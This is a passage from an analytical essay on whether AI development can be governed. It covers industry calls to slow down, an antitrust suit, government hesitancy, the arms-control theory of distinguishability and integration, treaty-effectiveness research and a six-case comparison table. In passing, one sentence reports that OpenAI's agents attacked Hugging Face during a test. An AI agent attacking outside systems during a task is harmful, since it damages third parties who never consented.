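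If each company will slow down only when the others do, the obvious remedy is an agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development of the most advanced models, and CNA reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

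Whether or not the lawsuit succeeds, it makes cooperation legally risky. But legislators created this constraint and could relax it. They would have to be careful, because companies allowed to agree to delay products for safety could also use those agreements to protect their profits. Most of the competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

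### Why governments hesitate

Governments could require all companies to slow down, a choice that companies find difficult to make themselves. Chesterman thinks most governments worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because they fear that strict rules would drive developers elsewhere. Small countries usually have to accept rules that larger ones make. Companies also do most of the research. Industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models released in 2022. In Just Security, Chesterman concludes that interest in regulating AI is lowest among those with the most leverage over it and highest among those with the least.

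His own examples show that states can act when they are willing to accept the consequences. China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their value and split Alibaba into six. In 1858 Britain took over the territories and armies of the East India Company, which had been more powerful than any technology company is now. *Silicon Sovereigns* is still broadly right that governments outside the European Union are wary of new laws on AI. Three American states have regulated the most advanced models despite the risk that developers might leave, but their laws do not require developers to stop.

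Britain shows the same hesitation in its proposed "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham evidently believes that governments can still choose. But he has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), even though a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September. Because Britain prefers not to act first, the plan is evidence of constraint for now, and will become evidence of freedom only if countries sign something that changes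 what developers do.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this focus on developers is partly misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent determining its own future. They expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI, which they compare to electricity.

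Their main argument is that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate processes, and that the last usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Organisations are slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators can also intervene after a technology is in use. They added new curbs on trading after automated trades contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

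This is less opposed to Dafoe's theory than it sounds. Dafoe does not treat technology as an agent either, and competition could still eventually decide the outcome even if adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor add a reason to think that Collingridge's window may stay open longer. If hospitals, banks and schools take decades to reorganise around AI, governments will have time to learn about many harms before change becomes too difficult.

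They updated their position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

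The 2025 essay's argument works best for harms that depend on somebody deciding to use AI. A hospital, for example, can take ten years to decide whether to trust a new model. The essay holds that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran it.

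## Which properties predict governability better than human design?

Political scientists and economists have several explanations for why governments control some technologies and dangers better than others. Most are based on what inspectors can see, what countries would lose by holding back, and how many countries have to take part, rather than on whether people designed the thing being governed.

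### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Most weapons are closely related to some civilian technology. A plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and a rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this overlap hinders arms control much more for some technologies than for others, depending on how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the military and the civilian economy.

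Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships because they have large guns and heavy armour, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe also consider whether the military and civilian versions come from the same production process, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other.

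Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Aircraft are highly integrated because they do hundreds of jobs. Long-range rockets are niche because they do little besides launch satellites and deliver warheads.

When a weapon is hard to distinguish, governments need more information to detect cheating. When it is highly integrated, each inspection reveals more secrets. An inspector looking for banned armed drones in a factory could also learn about every other drone made there and which buildings to bomb in a war. Countries can often cope with one of these problems. When they face both, they need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them.

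To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so the list yields 29 episodes.

| Category | Episodes | Examples | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few barriers (easy to distinguish, niche) | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | Agreements on both |
| Detection problem (hard to distinguish, niche) | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, early long-range rockets | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on the other three |
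| Disclosure problem (easy to distinguish, integrated) | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| "Dead zone" (hard to distinguish, integrated) | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970 | Only one agreement, on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 show how countries can avoid a disclosure problem. They limited the size and number of warships but did not provide for inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction without going aboard.

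Outsiders can often find a nuclear plant but cannot tell what goes on inside, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors. Countries could accept them because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Fissile material is scarce, which gives inspectors something to look for, and the isolation of the nuclear industry helps explain why governments let them in.

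### Rockets and satellites

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect civilian sites as well as military ones. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

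By the early 1970s, missiles and space launchers had diverged. Engineers had made the launchers bigger to lift heavier loads, and crews still fired them from well-known sites with a lot of equipment. The military had moved its missiles into underground silos. In a 1971 report, American intelligence analysts easily told the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it agreed with the Soviet Union on limits to long-range missiles in the SALT talks.

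People designed the rockets of both 1964 and 1971, so human origin cannot explain why the later talks succeeded. Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the change to the new designs and where the military put the missiles. That supports the weak form of the design claim. But nobody seems to have changed the rockets to make them easier to govern, since silos protect missiles from attack and large launchers are useful for exploring space.

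The agreement also had other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, their arsenals had become more equal, and spy satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 report emphasised differences between the rockets rather than better cameras. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because an analyst needs good photographs to notice those differences.

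Satellites became harder to govern as their designers improved them. In 1966 American officials thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit. The next year, the Outer Space Treaty banned such bombs without providing for verification. But in the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could approach and dock with others. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Armies came to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

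The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about other military and civilian activities in space.

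Hostility between the two countries cannot fully explain these failures, because they reached other arms agreements in the same periods. They signed the SALT II treaty on missiles in June 1979, when the anti-satellite talks were already in trouble. In 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections of medium-range missiles, but then again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. These comparisons are more persuasive than the overall count of episodes because they involve the same governments at about the same time. Still, the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, which may have given it a reason to say that nobody could verify an anti-satellite treaty.

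### How much do the 29 episodes prove?

Humans designed all the technologies on the list, apart from the microbes in some biological weapons. Governments still failed to limit several of them, which is further evidence against the strong form of the design claim. But the list includes no reefs or climates, so it cannot show whether designed systems are easier to govern than natural ones.

The categories also depend on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe rated each technology as high or low on each property, and when the evidence conflicted, they decided which part mattered most. They also chose the dates when technologies changed category. Rockets and space technology both switch in 1970, and someone who already knows how the negotiations went could unintentionally choose a date that suits the theory. But they published their coding rules and case studies, so other researchers can challenge particular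 ratings.

Their standard for success is also flexible. They count an agreement without inspections in the theory's favour if the weapon is easy to distinguish, because intelligence services can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective verification either, but they treat it as a flawed agreement that confirms how hard arms control is in the dead zone. Both readings are sensible, but together they leave fewer results that could have contradicted the theory. A few episodes are weak evidence either way, such as the limits on airships, railway wagons and torpedoes that the victors in a war imposed.

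Vaynman and Volpe claim only that these properties matter when all else is equal, which it seldom is. Missiles were no harder to distinguish in February 2026 than before, but the United States and Russia still let New START expire. Vaynman and Volpe themselves note that China seems unwilling to consider limits until it has caught up with the United States.

### Where does AI belong?

AI appears to belong in the dead zone. Software that recognises objects in photographs can help a farmer count sheep or an army find tanks, and an inspector might have to examine the system's inner workings to tell the two uses apart. Because armed forces and companies will use AI in many other systems, that inspection could reveal much more than whether a country was complying. Vaynman and Volpe expect these obstacles to prevent agreements on military AI even once its effects are better understood.

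One proposal is to limit what countries do with AI instead of which systems they have. A government can see that someone has attacked a power grid without examining the attacker's software. But it can respond only after the damage is done.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, compares stages of AI development and finds that the distinction between civilian and military AI is unclear at every stage. A model trained to help doctors diagnose patients could also help medics on a battlefield, and adapting a general model costs much less than building a specialised one. Company rules about who may use a model, and for what, can make its purpose somewhat clearer. Among the inputs, Hickey considers compute the most promising place to look for a distinction, even though the same chips can run climate models or military simulations.

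Governments could avoid having to distinguish military AI from other AI by limiting all training runs above a certain size. Inspectors would then only have to find large runs and measure them. But countries would also have to give up some medical and commercial uses of AI, which would make this rule harder to accept. The dead zone is therefore a serious obstacle to banning only military AI, and a smaller one to slowing down AI in general.

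### A ship that inspectors could check

People can sometimes redesign a technology to solve a detection problem. Oil tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater for the return journey, then flush the oily water into the sea before loading more oil. Governments began negotiating limits in the 1920s but had no good way to measure what a ship released far from land.

A 1970s treaty required tankers to have separate tanks for seawater, and an inspector in port can easily see whether a ship has them. The economist Scott Barrett reports, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that compliance with this requirement was perfect and that countries with almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage had joined the treaty by November 2003.

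The new design also helped governments enforce the rule. A port can turn away a tanker that lacks the right tanks, and a tanker is worth more if it can enter more ports. Once enough ports applied the rule, owners had a commercial reason to follow it everywhere.

The requirement that oil tankers have separate tanks is a very strong example for supporters of the design claim, and it doesn't depend on anyone having designed the sea. But tankers were unusually well suited to such a requirement, because they have to enter port, where they can be inspected, and they can still carry oil with separate tanks. A similar requirement for AI would need a visible feature that developers could not fake and that left the model useful.

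### Who gains from cheating?

Detecting violations hardly matters if nobody wants to cheat. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 because it shares a road border with Spain, and Sweden switched in 1967. Neither needed inspectors to make it comply, because driving on a different side from its neighbours was itself a disadvantage.

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal calls problems like this benign and contrasts them with malign ones, in which countries' interests conflict. He helped turn the distinction into a scale for a comparative study of international regimes, meaning the rules and institutions that countries set up to deal with particular problems. The codebook of the Oslo/Seattle Project (1996) has four levels:

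| Type of problem | Relationship between countries | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Predominantly benign | They gain by coordinating | Pilots and air traffic controllers need a common language |
| Mixed | Shared and conflicting interests are about equal | Countries want a common technical standard but disagree about which |
| Moderately malign | One country's actions harm others | A factory pollutes a river that flows into another country |
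| Strongly malign | One country's gain is largely another's loss | Rivals compete for military superiority |

The illustrations, which are not from the codebook, show why the scale is largely independent of human design. People designed both radio equipment and missiles, yet agreeing on radio frequencies is much easier than agreeing on missile limits. Smallpox and tuna are both natural, but every country gained from the end of smallpox, while any tuna caught by one country's boats are no longer available to others.

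Miles and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental regime effectiveness*, used this approach to compare 14 regimes. Despite the title, the cases include satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation as well as whaling, salmon and oil pollution. According to *Intergovernmental Institutions*, their position is that how hard a problem is to solve depends mainly on how interests and power are distributed among countries. Some of the verdicts are clear from the book's chapter titles. The title of the whaling chapter is a question about whether the regime was "more failure than success", and the title of the chapter on Antarctic marine life describes better procedures without results.

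The codebook also covers how well scientists understood each problem. This matters because a country that would rather not act can use doubts about the science as a reason to wait. Even a benign problem may remain unsolved if nobody knows what to coordinate.

This method risks circular reasoning, because someone who knows that a treaty failed may conclude that the problem must have been malign. The codebook reduces the risk by having coders rate the problem on its merits and then, separately, as governments saw it at the time. But it still relies on expert judgement to estimate how much of any improvement the regime caused, which is the most difficult question.

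### What counts as success?

Young (2011) distinguishes between the rules and institutions that a regime produces, the changes in behaviour that follow, and progress on the problem itself. A regime can do well on the first two and badly on the third, as the Kyoto Protocol did.

Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal describe a formula that compares what happened with two imaginary alternatives:

effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) / (best possible result − result without the regime)

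Suppose factories would dump 100 tonnes of waste a year into a shared sea without a treaty. With the treaty they dump 60 tonnes, and the ideal amount is 20. The treaty's effectiveness is (60 − 100)/(20 − 100) = 50%, meaning it has achieved half the reduction needed to reach the ideal.

It is hard to estimate what would have happened without the regime. If the ideal number of nuclear-armed states is zero and there would have been 15 instead of today's nine, efforts to stop the spread were 40% effective. If there would have been 25, they were 64% effective. Historians can argue for either estimate, so they can judge the same record a modest or a considerable achievement.

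### One country, every country or the total

Economists call a benefit a public good if everyone can enjoy it without using it up and nobody can shut others out. This tempts countries to let others pay. Barrett points out that the temptation depends on how individual contributions combine. Suppose three countries contribute 1, 5 and 10 units of effort:

| Type of public good | What determines the result | Result | Example |
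|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | 10 | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | 1 | Eradicating a disease |
| Aggregate effort | The total | 16 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |

An asteroid is a wholly natural threat, but Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* predicts that governments would deal with one if engineers knew how, because a single rich country would gain enough from its own survival to justify paying for the whole project.

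A single country can prevent a disease from being eradicated, but that also gives each country a strong reason to eliminate it. If smallpox survives in only one country, eliminating it there ends the disease everywhere, and nobody has to pay for routine vaccination again. Barrett concludes that smallpox eradication was mainly a coordination problem, although some poor countries needed money to do their part.

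Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Discounted at 3% a year, those savings were worth 1.35/0.03 = $45 billion at the start, or 459 times the $98 million that the campaign received in international aid. The affected countries paid about two-thirds of the total cost themselves, and with their spending included, the benefits were around 150 times the costs. Even so, governments gave so little voluntarily that the campaign was short of money almost to the end.

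A weakest-link problem is much harder when some participants do not share the goal. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* applies the idea to companies that make DNA to order. Even if most of them check orders for dangerous sequences, a malicious customer can go to one that does not. Openly released AI models pose a similar problem, because one careless developer can publish what all the others keep private.

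When an outcome depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, each country bears the full cost of its own contribution but receives only part of the benefit. It may prefer to do little, whatever the others do. Having many countries involved also makes it harder to punish those that do too little. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and Canada stops, the United States can credibly threaten to stop as well. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the remaining members could have retaliated by polluting more, but this would have hurt all of them, and they continued without the United States.

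Governments can sometimes change these incentives. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made staying out costly once most countries had joined. The organisation that manages Atlantic tuna also threatened trade restrictions, but it had only about 35 members in 2006, so boats that ignored its rules could sell their fish in many other countries. Trade restrictions worked better for CFCs because the Montreal Protocol covered nearly the whole market, and that coverage did not depend on chemists having designed CFCs.

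Climate policy might also become a coordination problem if countries knew exactly how much warming would cause a catastrophe. Each large emitter would then have good reason to help keep warming below that point, provided the others did too. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that uncertainty about the threshold brings back the temptation to leave the work to others. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that groups in laboratory games may need to know the threshold to within 10% to 30% before they reliably cooperate. Estimates of the Greenland ice sheet's threshold are much less precise than that.

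### What hundreds of treaty evaluations found

Theories about which problems are easy to govern would be more convincing if they matched the overall record of treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 224 quantitative evaluations. The work took ten years and included a search of 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders.

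The researchers compared treaties in six policy areas. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. The researchers had announced this comparison in their plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, before seeing the results.

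This pattern fits poorly with the claim that governability depends on human design. Security treaties deal largely with weapons, which people designed, and environmental treaties deal largely with damage to natural systems, but neither group did well. The successful treaties govern markets, which emerge from people's interactions rather than from a design.

Reciprocity explains governability better than human design does. Under a trade agreement, each country lowers its barriers in return for access to other markets, and it can raise them again against a partner that cheats. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* notes that human rights treaties involve no such exchange. If one government tortures prisoners, another gains nothing by doing the same in response.

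In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman describe studies that linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour and the main postwar trade agreement to decreases. One possible reason is that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement measures, such as financial penalties or expulsion, were the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties more effective. Rules on transparency and oversight were not linked to better results. This does not contradict Vaynman and Volpe, who were explaining whether countries can reach an agreement, not whether it then works. Countries may refuse to sign a treaty without inspectors, but the inspectors may still achieve little if no one acts on what they find.

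There are several reasons to be cautious about the averages. The researchers converted different outcomes to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. This lets them compare trade flows with rates of child labour, but it can favour subjects with plenty of data. Governments record trade in great detail, for example, while records of torture are much worse. If two treaties each improve an outcome by 2%, but the standard errors are 1% and 0.5%, their Z-statistics are 2 and 4.

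Averages also hide large differences within a policy area. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, and some members of the same research team call it a success in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024). Whether a treaty concerns the environment is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work.

### Six cases side by side

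*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to several factors. Substitutes were available, the benefits outweighed the costs, the danger was easy to explain, and scientists agreed about the cause. One can compare other cases on the same factors.

The scores in the following table are the author's judgement. They refer to these goals: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, preventing the development and release of dangerous AI, ending CFC production, limiting warming to 1.5°C, eradicating smallpox and keeping fish stocks healthy. "Cost of restraint" means what people who would have to change their behaviour would lose, compared with what they would gain. "Design" refers to the thing that governments try to limit, so the score for ozone is about CFCs, not the ozone layer.

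| Case | Number of actors | Ease of detection | Cost of restraint | Substitutes | Reversibility | Degree of design | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few | Medium | Medium | Some | Medium | High | Mixed |
| AI | Few | Low | High | Few | Medium | Medium | Poor |
| Ozone | Few | High | Low | Good | Medium | High | Good |
| Climate | Many | Medium | High | Some | Low | Medium | Poor |
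| Smallpox | Many | High | Low | Not needed | High | Low | Good |
| Fisheries | Many | Medium | Medium | Some | Medium | Low | Mixed |

The best predictor of success is how much actors give up by exercising restraint. The two cases that require little sacrifice have good records, the two that require a moderate amount have mixed ones, and the two that require a lot have poor ones. Ease of detection predicts success almost as well. Degree of human design does not predict it, since the two most designed cases have one good record and one mixed one, and so do the two least designed. The number of actors does not predict it either, because smallpox eradication succeeded even though it needed every country, while AI has only a few leading developers and a worse record.

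Six cases prove very little. Randomly shuffled cost scores would match the record perfectly only one time in 90, but one could test many properties. Someone who tested 60 irrelevant ones, each with two cases at every level, would have about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match. The person who assigned the scores also already knew the results. AI's record is particularly debatable because governments have only just begun to regulate it, and if it were rated "mixed", the match would no longer be perfect.

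Differences within a single case are better evidence, because fewer other things vary. Most countries have found that they lose fairly little by going without nuclear weapons. Countries that already have them think they would lose much more by giving them up, even though the technology is the same, and few have done so. Similarly, governments have agreed to cut HFCs much more readily than CO2.

Being cheap to give up is not enough to make a technology governable. Both superpowers saw dangers in an anti-satellite arms race, but they could not agree on how to verify a ban. Cost also depends partly on design. Chemists made CFCs cheap to give up, and engineers are making coal cheaper to give up by improving solar panels. A table that lists cost and design in separate columns obscures this connection.
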